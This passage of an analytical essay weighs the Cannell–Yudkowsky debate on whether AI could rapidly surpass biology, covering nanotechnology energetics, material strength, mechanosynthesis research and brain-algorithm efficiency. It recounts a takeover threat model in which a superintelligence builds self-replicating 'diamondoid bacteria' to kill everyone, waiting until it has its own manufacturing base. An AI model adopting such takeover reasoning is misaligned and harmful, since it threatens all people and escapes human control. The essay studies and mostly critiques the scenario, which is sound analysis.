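| Computing per watt | 10¹⁶ instructions per second | A current GPU: 10¹² to 10¹³ low-precision operations |

The speeds follow from the small size of the machines. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to place them all, so finishing in 10⁴ seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ arms. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) puts Drexler's arm design at 4 million atoms. All the arms together would weigh less than half a gram, and in four seconds each could place as many atoms as it contains. The arithmetic is consistent, so the dispute is about whether such an arm could work.

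Drexler's logic gates would lose less energy than it takes to erase a bit, so they would have to be largely reversible. Cannell's estimates for conventional machines therefore don't apply to them. By Drexler's figures, a one-cubic-centimetre computer drawing 100 kilowatts could run 10²¹ instructions per second. If one instruction did the work of one synaptic event, that would match a million brains, even using the high estimate of the brain's synaptic events.

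Official reviewers have been cautious or dismissive. According to Open Philanthropy, the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems. The Royal Society said it had seen no evidence that such machines were possible, but only two pages of its report dealt with the subject, and they seem to concern the roaming assemblers. The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, though they disagreed about which parts.

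### Why an AI would want it

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, offers nanotechnology as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In his scenario, the AI first gets a simple factory built from proteins. The factory makes better machines out of diamond-like material, and these machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky called them "diamondoid bacteria". *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023) traces the phrase to a tweet he posted in September 2021.

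Yudkowsky's scenario requires nanomachines that can build things as well as kill people. In comments under *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, someone suggested that an engineered pandemic would be a more convincing example. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence has no reason to kill the people who keep its computers running until it has its own manufacturing base. He pointed to algae as proof that such a base can be tiny. Algae are self-reproducing, solar-powered factories about a micrometre across, and an AI might repurpose them to build computers.

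The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, expects a feedback loop in which nanofactories make computers thousands of times more powerful and thousands of times cheaper, and machines running on those computers design new nanofactory products far faster than human engineers can. Open Philanthropy worries most that the technology would make new weapons easier to design and much cheaper to mass-produce. It is less worried about "grey goo", the scenario in which self-copying machines consume the living world. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that this could not happen by accident, because somebody would have to design the machines for it.

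In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell agrees that a sudden jump in hardware would probably require nanotechnology, which he calls "probably mostly a pipe dream". He argues that cells are already Pareto-optimal nanorobots, and that any nanotechnology that works will closely resemble them. An AI that took this route would end up with something like a million brains in vats, which would save energy but take years or decades to train. His reason, given in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, is that energy efficiency is the main constraint on anything that copies itself, and that no superintelligence will improve much on biology's efficiency unless it can rewrite the laws of physics.

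### The energy needed to copy a cell

Cannell's main example is DNA, which he says cells copy "using near minimal energy". Each new letter arrives carrying three phosphate groups. Joining it to the strand and splitting apart the two leftover phosphates uses two high-energy phosphate bonds, or about 1 eV. Choosing one letter from four specifies two bits, for which the Landauer limit at body temperature is 0.037 eV. So the copying step uses about 27 times as much energy as the limit.

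*The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life* (2017) finds that bacteria use about 100 times the Landauer limit to copy DNA. It also gives a higher estimate of the minimum, 5.8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules (0.36 eV) per letter, which is ten times its other estimates and would cut the ratio to about ten. Cannell's 2021 claim that cells are within a factor of ten of the minimum is therefore defensible under the highest estimate and optimistic under the others.

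Making protein gives a similar result. Adding one amino acid uses about four phosphate bonds, or 2 eV. Choosing it from 20 kinds takes 4.3 bits of information, for which the Landauer limit is 0.08 eV. Cells copy DNA and make protein for less than the 1 eV per bit that Cannell thinks a reliable conventional device needs, partly because they tolerate more errors. The enzyme that copies DNA makes about one mistake in ten million letters before other enzymes make repairs. Evolution produced a very different result in the brain, where an average synaptic event uses about 600,000 times as much energy as copying one letter of DNA.

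For the cell as a whole, people often cite a calculation by the physicist Jeremy England. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, a preprint he published in a journal the following year, derived a minimum for the heat a bacterium releases when it copies itself. He used the general law behind the limit on symmetric bit erasure, which ties the heat of a process to how unlikely its reverse is. Here the backward process is a bacterium falling apart into the food it came from. England argued that this is even less likely than every peptide bond in the cell breaking on its own. Peptide bonds link amino acids into proteins, and an *E. coli* cell has about 1.6 billion of them. His minimum heat, in units of kT, is

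2n ln(nτ_b/τ_d) − ΔS,

where n is the number of bonds, τ_b the time a bond lasts in water (about 600 years), τ_d the time the cell takes to divide (20 minutes), and ΔS the change in the system's own entropy. The 2 is there because the likeliest way back, in his account, involves two cells falling apart. The first term comes to about 75 kT per bond, and he allows at most 10 kT more for the entropy. A dividing cell actually releases 220 kT per bond, or 1.5 billionths of a joule in all. England concluded that *E. coli* gives off less than three times the physical minimum.

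The preprint's formula seems to overstate the minimum. If each bond's chance of breaking is 20 minutes divided by 600 years, or about 6 in 100 million, then the chance that all n bonds break is that number raised to the power n. The magnitude of its natural logarithm is 16.6 per bond, with no extra n inside the logarithm. The first term then falls to 33 kT per bond, and the measured heat is five to seven times the minimum.

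A more basic objection concerns what the minimum means. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general law but rejects the usual reading of England's result, as a link between a replicator's heat and how fast it grows and decays. Suppose that each replicator has a fixed chance of copying itself and a fixed chance of turning back into its ingredients. Applied to a population of n replicators, England's law then requires each new copy to release entropy of at least

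ln(g/δ) + ln n,

where g is the growth rate and δ the decay rate. This grows without limit as the population grows, but each copy releases a fixed amount, so no real replicator can behave this way.

Real cells and molecules mostly decay into something other than their ingredients. England applied his formula to an RNA molecule that copies itself by joining two pieces and releasing a pair of phosphates. He assumed that the molecule decays when water splits the strand, which takes years. He calculated a minimum heat of 7 kilocalories per mole, against about 10 measured, and concluded that a DNA version could not grow as fast because DNA lasts millions of years. But splitting the strand with water doesn't reverse the joining reaction, because the phosphates aren't reattached. Kolchinsky argues that growth and this kind of decay are separate processes, and that no universal law ties a replicator's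 durability to the heat released in making it. England's ratio is therefore weak evidence that cells are near a limit.

### Energy per kilogram, and sunlight

Advocates of nanotechnology have made their own comparison with bacteria, in joules of energy used per kilogram built.

| Process | Joules per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Drexler's factory machinery, running almost reversibly | about 10⁵ |
| *E. coli* growing on glucose | 4.8 × 10⁷ |
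| Chemical steps Drexler envisaged for molecular manufacturing | about 10⁸ |
| The first assembler designed by Freitas and Merkle | 0.4 to 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |

Freitas and Merkle call the *E. coli* figure very good for an irreversible process, and their own machine would use 80 to 300 times as much. They begin their estimate of the method's minimum energy by assuming that the machine loses the full energy of each bond it makes. That is about 7 eV per carbon atom, or 5.6 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram of carbon, which is already more than the bacterium uses. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* predicts that building a product would take about as much energy as burning the same weight of wood or coal releases, and cost around a dollar per kilogram.

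Drexler's 10⁵, which looks like a vast improvement on biology, could apply only to a factory that receives energy-rich ingredients. The machines in *AGI Ruin* would have to make diamond from the carbon dioxide in the air. Burning a kilogram of carbon releases about 3.3 × 10⁷ joules, so turning carbon dioxide back into a kilogram of carbon takes at least as much, however good the machine. A carbon replicator that lived on air and sunlight would therefore need at least about two-thirds as much energy per kilogram as *E. coli*.

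Collecting sunlight better could bring larger gains, although Cannell disputes this too. He compares the best research solar cells, which turn 47.6% of light into electricity, with an experiment on the alga *Chlorella* that he says reached 46.8%. He calls both impractical and says he chose photosynthesis because others had cited it as evidence that evolution is inefficient.

The algae figure can't be the efficiency of photosynthesis in sunlight. Photosynthesis needs at least eight photons to fix one carbon atom into sugar. Eight red photons of the kind chlorophyll uses carry about 14.6 eV (1.8 eV each), and the sugar stores about 5 eV per carbon atom, so the maximum efficiency is 34% with ideal light and no other losses. In sunlight, the maximum falls to about 12%, because more than half the energy arrives at wavelengths that plants can't use and blue photons carry more energy than the process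 needs. Algae in practice reach a few per cent, while ordinary solar panels reach more than 20%. The panel's real advantage is smaller than this difference, because the panel produces electricity while algae produce food that they can store and build with.

Sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A replicator made of film ten micrometres thick would weigh about 35 grams per square metre if it were as dense as diamond. If it used as much energy per kilogram as *E. coli* and collected 5% of the light, it would take about two days to gather enough energy to double. With solar cells that are 22% efficient, it would take about ten hours. The best research cells and a perfect manufacturing process would cut that to between three and four hours.

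Cannell is roughly right, then, about machines that live on sunlight and air. Physical limits allow perhaps a tenfold improvement on algae, far less than a millionfold. But energy isn't always what limits growth. bhauth (2023) notes in *Grey goo is unlikely* that iron shortages often limit algae and bacteria. Nor does sunlight limit a factory connected to a power station. At 10⁸ joules per kilogram, one gigawatt would produce ten kilograms of machinery every second.

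### Why flesh is weaker than diamond

Yudkowsky's own argument is mostly about strength. For about fifteen years he has told general audiences that weak forces akin to static cling hold proteins together, whereas a designer could use covalent bonds, the strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. Critics objected that the backbone of every protein is a chain of covalent bonds. He replied that a structure is only as strong as its weakest joints, as with steel beams joined by sticky tape.

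A carbon-carbon bond does take much more energy to break, about 3.5 eV, than the hydrogen bonds that help hold a folded protein in shape, which take roughly 0.1 to 0.3 eV. A physicist in the thread thought "glue" was a fairer comparison than static cling, since hydrogen bonds also hold ice together.

Yudkowsky attributes the weak joints to evolution's small steps, each of which has to help on its own. Weak forces suit this process because a protein with one altered amino acid usually folds into something similar, while few small changes to a structure held together by strong bonds produce another that works. Small steps also make it hard to evolve inventions that need several parts at once, such as a wheel and its bearing, which are useless without each other. Yudkowsky knew of only three cases in which evolution had produced a freely rotating wheel, including ATP synthase. Improving one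 part also achieves little if another fails first, so stronger bones don't help an animal whose muscles tear before its bones break.

bhauth, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, answers most of this point by point. Rotating machinery is common in cells, including enzymes that unwind DNA and the motors that drive bacterial tails. It is rare in proteins only because back-and-forth motion usually does the job with smaller parts. Large wheels are useless to animals for other reasons, since blood vessels can't cross a rotating joint and the natural world has few smooth surfaces. Stronger bones would help even if muscle tore first, because a stronger bone could be lighter.

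The sharpest disagreement is about diamond bones. Yudkowsky thought enzymes that make diamond might need only three lucky changes at once. bhauth says the obstacle is chemical. Enzymes join carbon atoms by stabilising an unstable intermediate, usually one with a temporary double bond. A carbon atom in diamond is already bonded to three others when the last one arrives, so it can't form a double bond, and every remaining route involves intermediates too reactive for an enzyme to make or survive. A commenter who at first thought repeated carbon additions looked feasible later agreed that this would be "VERY hard". Bones use calcium phosphate because it forms from water-soluble ions that proteins can carry. If bhauth is right, the lack of diamond bones is weak evidence about how well evolution searches.

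bhauth also separates the strength of a bond from the strength of an object. Real materials fail where cracks start and spread, so most are at least ten times weaker than their bonds would suggest.

| Material | Tensile strength (billions of pascals) |
|---|---|
| Wood, along the grain | about 0.1 |
| Diamond film grown from gas | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| Structural steel | about 0.5 |
| Good spider silk | about 1 |
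| Carbon fibre | 3 to 7 |
| Drexler's claim for *Nanosystems* materials | over 50 |

Weight for weight, wood beats the diamond film. Diamond is also brittle. One commenter put its toughness, or resistance to cracking, at about 2 on the standard scale, compared with 2 to 4 for bone and up to 20 where the bone's structure deflects a crack. Someone in the exchange, apparently Yudkowsky, said they had not expected bone to survive a sudden blow better than diamond, and that this changed which metaphors seemed valid. But laboratories have made diamond with a fine internal structure that scores above 26, so a designed material could be both hard and tough.

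The physicist who preferred "glue" thought the best material a designer could make would be a composite of diamond and graphene, with layers arranged to stop cracks, as in bone or mother-of-pearl. By this estimate, it would resist damage better than any biological material, but by less than a factor of ten, because spider silk already comes close to the limit of its own covalent bonds. Drexler's figure is much higher, at 50 times the strength of good silk, and assumes material with almost no flaws.

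Weak bonds are also useful. An enzyme has to change shape to grip a molecule and let it go, and at body temperature only weak bonds can break and re-form thousands of times a second. Philip Ball describes in *Chemistry World* how muscle shares its load among many weak bonds, so some can break and re-form without the tissue failing. Unlike a diamond frame, soft tissue made of weakly bonded parts can grow, heal and recycle itself.

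Evolved and engineered devices differ most in abilities that have little to do with energy efficiency. Some microbes grow at 100 °C, but according to bhauth none could at 200 °C, because the weak bonds in their enzymes would fail. Gas turbines run at well over 1,000 °C. Optical fibres carry signals far faster than nerves. Aircraft and rockets go where no animal can. These gaps show that cells can make only a small part of what physics permits, which supports Yudkowsky. But people built all of these devices in large factories, and none can copy itself. One commenter asked why strength should matter to a self-sustaining nanotechnology, since solar collectors can lie flat on the ground.

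### Sticky fingers and diamond tips

The best-known scientific attack on Drexler came from Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of 60 carbon atoms. Rintamaki, who sides with Drexler, retells the exchange. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley objected that atoms would stick to the machine's "fingers" when it tried to put them down, and that there would be no room for the ten or so fingers needed to control all the atoms in a reaction. Drexler replied that experimenters had already placed single atoms, and that a reaction needs only about three controlled contacts in such a small space. In 2003 the two exchanged letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Smalley said that controlling a reaction required something "very much like an enzyme", and accused Drexler of frightening children. Drexler called for more research on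 complete systems. Open Philanthropy found nobody who thought the exchange had settled the question.

A 2003 experiment weakens the sticky-fingers objection. A Japanese team used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pick single silicon atoms out of a crystal at 78 kelvin and put others back, by mechanical force alone. Rintamaki regards this as proof that mechanosynthesis is possible. He lists four further milestones on the way to Drexler's factory: a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. In 2024 he described more recent proposals for placing atoms vertically as hard to scale up.

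titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed attempts to build diamond structures atom by atom. Freitas and Merkle helped start the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. In a plan on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, the collaborators estimated that about $5 million over five years would be enough to place carbon atoms at chosen positions on diamond and to build very simple structures. They expected commercial nanofactories by 2030.

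Most of the work was simulation. In one study, the tool was a small cage of atoms holding a pair of carbon atoms at its tip.

1. The tool lowers the carbon pair onto a diamond surface. The pair bonds to the surface, which releases about 3 eV.
2. The tool pulls away, which takes about 5 eV. A machine can supply this by force.
3. The pair has to stay behind. It tends not to, because coming away with the tool takes less energy than staying on the surface.

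The simulated tool failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon tip. A later study with better simulations reported that the germanium tool always succeeded, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also showed that two tools would ruin each other if they touched.

Only one team tried the experiments. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, joined the project after arguing against it in a debate. His group spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of the surface. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, researchers can repair it by pressing it gently into the silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. They turned to silicon, where they built a mechanical switch. Moriarty told titotal that 33 years after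 physicists first positioned single atoms, nobody had assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with such tips.

titotal concluded that diamond nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Advocates' forecasts have a poor record. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The published record may not show everything, though. A speaker's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* says that he joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008 to develop diamondoid nanotechnology with two of its leading advocates, and that Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017.

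### Whether a machine could live without enzymes

*Grey goo is unlikely* gives a chemical argument against the self-copying machines. It defines a nanorobot as a microscopic replicator that works differently from all known life and is superior for that reason, then tries to show that each proposed difference fails.

Drexler's reactions need a vacuum, because the carbon fragments involved would react with air or water. A microscopic machine that has to keep taking in material would also keep letting in gas, and pumping it out would use too much energy for the machine to compete with bacteria. Without liquid inside, small parts also stick together, since surface forces are relatively much stronger at that scale. With water inside, the machine needs flexible organic catalysts that work in water and recognise particular molecules, which means enzymes. At ordinary temperatures, enzymes shake so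 much that a rigid arm holding one couldn't place anything accurately.

By this stage the machine has enzymes, ribosomes to make them and a supply of amino acids, so rigid arms would be useful only for building more rigid arms. A diamond shell would also make it hard for the machine to open up and divide, because no known process removes carbon from diamond at low temperature.

Replies to the post raised two objections to this argument. Thomas Kwa pointed out that the simulated diamond tools don't resemble enzymes, so the claim that controlled chemistry always needs enzymes is too strong. bhauth answered that those tools need a vacuum and starting chemicals that nothing like an enzyme could make. Another reader argued that a machine needn't reproduce faster than bacteria to be important. An engineer could use modified organisms to gather material and grow, and use dry machinery in a vacuum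 only for valuable products such as computers. Chip factories already spend more energy on each new generation of transistors because the transistors are better.

This defence doesn't include the single self-sufficient superbug of *AGI Ruin*, but it still includes what Yudkowsky says the AI needs, a manufacturing base that doesn't depend on people. The chemistry of small cells doesn't rule out a factory large enough to contain a vacuum chamber.

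bhauth also claims that if a mind a little smarter than John von Neumann could invent grey goo, bhauth would at least be able to see how. That is a weak reason to rule out what a far more capable designer could find. The post itself shows that evolution has missed things. It calls two of the cell's central energy pathways optimal, and then links to bhauth's own design for a more efficient way of capturing carbon dioxide. If the design works, cells are not Pareto-optimal in the strict sense Cannell's wording suggests, although they may be close.

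### Designing proteins with AI

Drexler prefers to begin with soft materials, folding proteins and DNA into simple machines that help build harder ones. Richard Jones, a physicist and critic of Drexler, also thought soft materials were the more promising route, but doubted that they would lead to hard machines. Moriarty was more enthusiastic about building with microscope tips. Laboratories have folded DNA into boxes and other shapes, and titotal reports a DNA robot that targeted tumours in mice.

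AI has changed the soft route most. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes that proteins fold into, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to two of its developers and to David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer. In 2025 Baker's group published enzymes, designed from scratch with the help of AI, that split ester bonds, a common type of chemical bond. These enzymes work in water and flex as natural enzymes do, but are slower than the best natural ones. Protein design so far fits Cannell's prediction that workable nanotechnology will look like biology, and it also supplies the tools that the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario would start with.

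AlphaFold has also weakened one argument against rapid progress. titotal wrote that the equations of quantum chemistry are too hard to solve exactly, so an AI couldn't replace experiments with calculation. A commenter answered that protein folding is also intractable in the general case, but that this hadn't prevented useful predictions. titotal's 2023 judgement that AI would mainly help write code and speed up some calculations is already out of date.

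The objection about laboratory work has held up better. Someone still has to order parts, prepare clean surfaces and find out why the last attempt failed, and a robotic laboratory that could do all this would take a long time to build. titotal also doubts that protein machines would solve the problems that stopped Moriarty. If a computer-controlled microscope can't hold a tool steadily enough to build with diamond, it isn't obvious that a wobbling protein could.

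## Whether the brain's algorithms are near a limit

Chip factories take years to build, but a better algorithm can run on existing chips. An AI that learned to do the same thinking with a hundredth of the computation could use that method within days, even if its hardware could not become much more energy-efficient. The efficiency of the brain's algorithms therefore matters more to the argument about fast takeoff than the brain's energy efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is also much harder to measure, because nobody can write down the brain's algorithms.

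Yudkowsky puts the brain's software at under 1% of the theoretical maximum, which implies that at least a hundredfold improvement is possible. He inferred this figure from the inefficiency of neurons. Cannell also reasons from neurons to software, but starts from the premise that neurons are efficient.

### Evolution and deep learning

Cannell thinks evolution made neurons about as good as conventional hardware can be, and he infers that it probably did well with the brain's learning rules too. In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he admitted that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware.

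He also argues that evolution and human researchers converged on similar methods. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he writes that evolution has been building neural networks for half a billion years and reached similar general solutions in several distantly related groups of animals. Human researchers then reached the same solution, neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. In his view, a method thousands of times better would have to be in a remote part of the design space that both searches missed, and it would have to run well on the chips that manufacturers now build for neural networks.

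This dispute rests on a disagreement about how the brain is organized. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell traces Yudkowsky's low opinion of the brain to evolved modularity, a hypothesis from evolutionary psychology that the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms. If so, a cleaner design could easily outperform it. Cannell prefers the universal learning hypothesis, which holds that the brain runs one general learning algorithm and that its ability depends mostly on how much computing goes into training it. He thinks OpenAI settled the matter when it made its GPT models far more capable mainly by scaling them up.

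The GPT models are good evidence that a general learner can achieve a lot without built-in tricks. They are weaker evidence about efficiency, since a general method can also be wasteful. Convergence between evolution and AI research is weak evidence of efficiency too, because both could have settled on the first method that worked, one that was easy to find. In a later debate in 2025, a participant pointed out that several newer network designs match transformers, the design behind most language models, without clearly beating them, and took this to mean that the remaining gains come from scale. Someone replied that the shared ceiling might be a limit of the whole approach.

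Cannell compares AI to video games, where he says programmers learned to use nearly all of each new console's power within a few years. He expects AI software to stay close to the limits of its hardware as well. One reader doubted the analogy because game studios mostly try to save programmers' time. Hobbyists who compete to write tiny programs have fitted elaborate animations into 64 kilobytes, which suggests that commercial software falls well short of what its hardware can do.

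### From efficient neurons to efficient thinking

Differences between people make it harder to infer from the efficiency of neurons that human thinking is also efficient. Human brains share roughly the same design and use roughly the same power, yet some people are vastly better at physics than others. One commenter asked why, if Einstein needed no more computing than an average person, an AI couldn't gain by going further in whatever direction Einstein's brain differed.

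Cannell answered that fame exaggerates ability, because whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit and people who were nearly as able are forgotten. He also thinks that human ability levels off at the top. If the brain's design left a lot of room for improvement, he would expect at least one of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived to have been ten or a hundred times as able as John von Neumann. He attributes some of the variation in ability to harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed, and much of the rest to different experience, since two networks trained on different data are hard to compare. He added that we shouldn't expect evolution to make everyone a scientist, because the traits that help often require a longer childhood.

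The reply about mutations is doubtful. Another commenter said genetic studies had largely ruled out mutations as the main cause of differences in IQ, and that these differences, like differences in height, mostly come from many common gene variants that each add a little. If so, nobody has ever had all the favourable variants, and the best human so far needn't be near the best that the same basic design allows. The argument from history is better, but it applies only to brains that had to fit through a birth canal and grow up in about twenty years.

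Cannell accepts that the best programmers may be about ten times as productive as ordinary ones, depending on the task. That is a large advantage for an AI company that can copy its best model, but far short of the many orders of magnitude that a foom requires.

Evolution has also had far too little time to adapt the brain to science and programming. Cannell replied that this hardly matters, because the "software" of the human mind changes at the speed of culture. His critic pointed out that culture can change only what a brain learns. The brain's basic architecture, its learning rates and what it finds rewarding are still those of hunter-gatherers, whereas developers can change all of these in an AI system without making a new chip. Cannell thinks a sufficiently flexible network learns most of its own architecture, so the starting point makes little difference.

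That may be right about wiring, but it doesn't address rewards. A brain could learn very efficiently and still spend most of its effort on gossip and status. Cannell's appeal to culture also weakens his original inference. If people owe their scientific methods to a few centuries of culture, then half a billion years of evolution did not optimise those methods, and we can't infer anything about them from the quality of neurons. One commenter thought that many mathematical ideas throughout history have let a program run faster, use less memory and give better answers.

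### What AlphaZero showed

Yudkowsky's example of what better software can do is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. In *AGI Ruin* he noted that it surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of this, without studying any human games.

Cannell thinks it did so through speed. AlphaZero trained on 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than any person could. DeepMind reported about 21 million games in a 34-hour run. At the rate Cannell assumes for a professional, 40,000 games in ten years, a person would need more than 5,000 years to play that many. (In 2022 he had claimed that AlphaZero reached champion level after only about 40,000 games, which is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's figure.)

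Whether people or AlphaZero learn Go more efficiently depends on the measure. People learn hundreds of times more per game played, but AlphaZero learns far more per day. Cannell concedes that AlphaZero also needs much less computation, because its network is tiny next to a brain. He argues that nearly all of a brain's capacity is wasted on Go, because a few simple rules predict exactly what the board will look like after any move. In his view, the brain's size helps in the real world, which is so much larger than the world of Go that a bigger network keeps making better predictions.

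Several readers thought Cannell was underrating Go. One objected that a problem can be simple to state and still extremely hard to master, as with modern ciphers, whose rules fit on a few pages but which nobody can break. To test how well a network plays without searching ahead, this reader used the one from Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program. It outplayed a fairly weak computer opponent, but then blundered in a winning position and drew. Others recommended a newer, stronger network, and the reader drew a fast game against a related one. Cannell said that none of this contradicted him, because deep search helps much less in a world that is large, partly random and not fully known.

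Another reader asked why, if complexity favours brains, AI had beaten the best human players at Dota 2, a video game far more complicated than Go. Cannell replied that a cheap processor can simulate Dota 2 perfectly, so its world is still very simple, and suggested driving as a fairer test. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, though their makers needed far more driving data than any learner driver gets. This fits his claim that machines win by practising more, but it also suggests that they can win in a complicated world.

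A fast takeoff depends largely on where a machine can get practice. AlphaZero could generate games as fast as its chips allowed, and the rules determined the winner. Mathematics is similar, as a commenter pointed out when Cannell argued that a learner's experience limits how far it can go. A machine can set itself endless problems and check its proofs by computer. The same is true of programming where tests are reliable. In biology or engineering, the machine has to wait for experiments, so poor data efficiency would slow it greatly.

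### A brain three times larger

One critic asked Cannell what would happen if engineers ran a brain-like algorithm with three times as many neurons as any human has. Such a machine could presumably hold in mind at once a thought that a person would have to break into pieces, and the person might miss the connections between them. The critic expected the machine to have more insight than any human who has ever lived.

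Cannell thought the extra neurons would mostly be wasted. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that a language model gets the most from a fixed amount of computing when it is trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Cannell estimates that a person thinks through about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, so a brain with 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses has about 20,000 synapses per token. This leaves out what people learn from sight and touch, but the brain still seems very large for the amount of experience it gets. He would rather use the computing to run a smaller network faster, so that it learns sooner.

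The critic argued by analogy that because one human can do far more science than any number of chimpanzees working together at high speed, a single brain three times the size of ours might outdo any number of ordinary human ones. Schoenemann, who studies brain evolution, describes an increase in brain volume of about three times in our own ancestry. He argues that this growth must have brought some substantial benefit, because brain tissue uses so much energy, large brains mature slowly and large heads make birth dangerous. He adds that nobody knows exactly which abilities selection favoured.

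Cannell thinks the growth mattered mainly because it led to language. He estimates that a human brain gets about ten times as much training as a chimpanzee's, because it is larger, has a longer childhood and differs somewhat in design. But a chimpanzee learns only from its own life, roughly 10⁸ seconds of experience, and most of what it learns dies with it. A human has about 10⁹ seconds and spends much of that time absorbing a compressed version of what everybody else has learned. Human knowledge could therefore grow with the population, and Cannell thinks this transition happens only once. He says a larger brain would pick up more skills but wouldn't change the way knowledge accumulates.

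Cannell's critics doubted that language was the last step of this kind. Humans had fire and stone tools for a very long time before farming, and one commenter thought that a few new ideas in Renaissance Europe had been enough to set off the Industrial Revolution. Another noted that people can pass on only what they can put into words, and that much of a great scientist's skill and intuition is therefore lost when they die. A digital mind could be copied whole, and perhaps merged with others. Cannell agreed that these losses are real, but thought that civilisation already preserves most of its important knowledge in writing.

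This is a large concession. If language transformed what humans could do by letting them pass on part of what they know, then copying a trained mind with all its skills might also matter a good deal. He gives good reasons to think that size alone brings diminishing returns, but much weaker reasons to think that every big change in how minds share knowledge has already happened.

### Computing in a lifetime and in a training run

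Cannell bases his estimate of how much computing a human-level AI needs on the brain. At 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, a brain goes through 10²³ events in 10⁹ seconds (32 years). A GPU would need about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) to do the same work, because it can't easily skip idle connections. By his figures, a single GPU could do 10²³ FLOPs in about three years, but would take some 3,000 years to fetch that many numbers from memory. Allowing for these limits, he puts the equivalent of a human lifetime at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOPs.

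| Estimate | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Training a future brain-like AI, according to Steven Byrnes | about 2 × 10²² |
| A human lifetime, according to a commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay | about 3 × 10²³ |
| A human lifetime in GPU terms, according to Cannell | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Training GPT-4, mostly in 2022 | about 2 × 10²⁵ |

Cannell predicted a range of training compute at which AI would reach human level, and GPT-4 falls in the middle of it. In 2023 he judged that GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person but still lacked much of an expert's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. By 2025 the largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to the research group Epoch AI. His prediction was therefore about right for impressive general ability but somewhat low for matching people in all areas. By his own figures, language models at that stage got less from their computing than a brain does.

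Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. Cotra's 2020 forecast had assumed a halving every two to three years. If the eight-month rate has held since 2022, a model as good as GPT-4 would now take about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, which is below the low end of Cannell's range for a human lifetime.

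The improvement came through many small steps, as Cannell expected, and the total is large, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that software had a long way to go. But all of it started from methods less efficient than the brain's, so it mostly measures how fast AI has been catching up. There are only guesses about how far algorithms could go beyond the brain. Cannell says he has found potential gains of a few orders of magnitude, and thinks AI developers will need much of that just to reach powerful general AI. A commenter on his essay guessed that software could improve by one to three orders of magnitude before progress would have to wait for new hardware. Yudkowsky's hundredfold minimum is within that range, so the two sides' numbers are closer than their tone suggests, although they measure the improvement from different starting points.

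### Byrnes's simple core

In June 2025, Byrnes argued for a fast takeoff in *Foom & Doom 1*. He agrees with Cannell that the cortex runs a single general learning algorithm, but disagrees that AI researchers have found it.

The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. There are dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers do. Byrnes reasons that if any of them were complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does what people do, and nobody has. Yet the cortex's algorithm has to be simple enough for the genome to specify, and it changed little in the short time since humans and chimpanzees diverged. He calls this algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks language models lack it and compensate with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

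Once somebody finds the core algorithm, he expects training to need about a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022, which gives the first figure in the table. One gaming GPU might be enough. His earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, treats the brain's own computing as an upper bound on what such an AI would need. Cannell's lowest figure is 50 times higher, mostly because of how a GPU handles memory and idle connections. A commenter on the 2025 essay, who had mostly agreed with Cannell after the earlier exchanges, objected that counting FLOPs overstates how well GPUs compare with the brain, because the brain's strength lies in moving signals among a huge number of connections. By Cannell's figures, it would take about 100 GPUs to fetch data as fast as a brain's synapses operate. The objection fails if the core algorithm can do without most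 of those connections, but nobody can check that before finding the algorithm.

Another participant doubted that anything fundamental was missing, and cited the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already worked out much of how the cortex learns. Byrnes's main evidence, that nobody has a working theory of the cortex, doesn't refute this, because engineers could have found an equivalent method without being able to recognise it in the brain.

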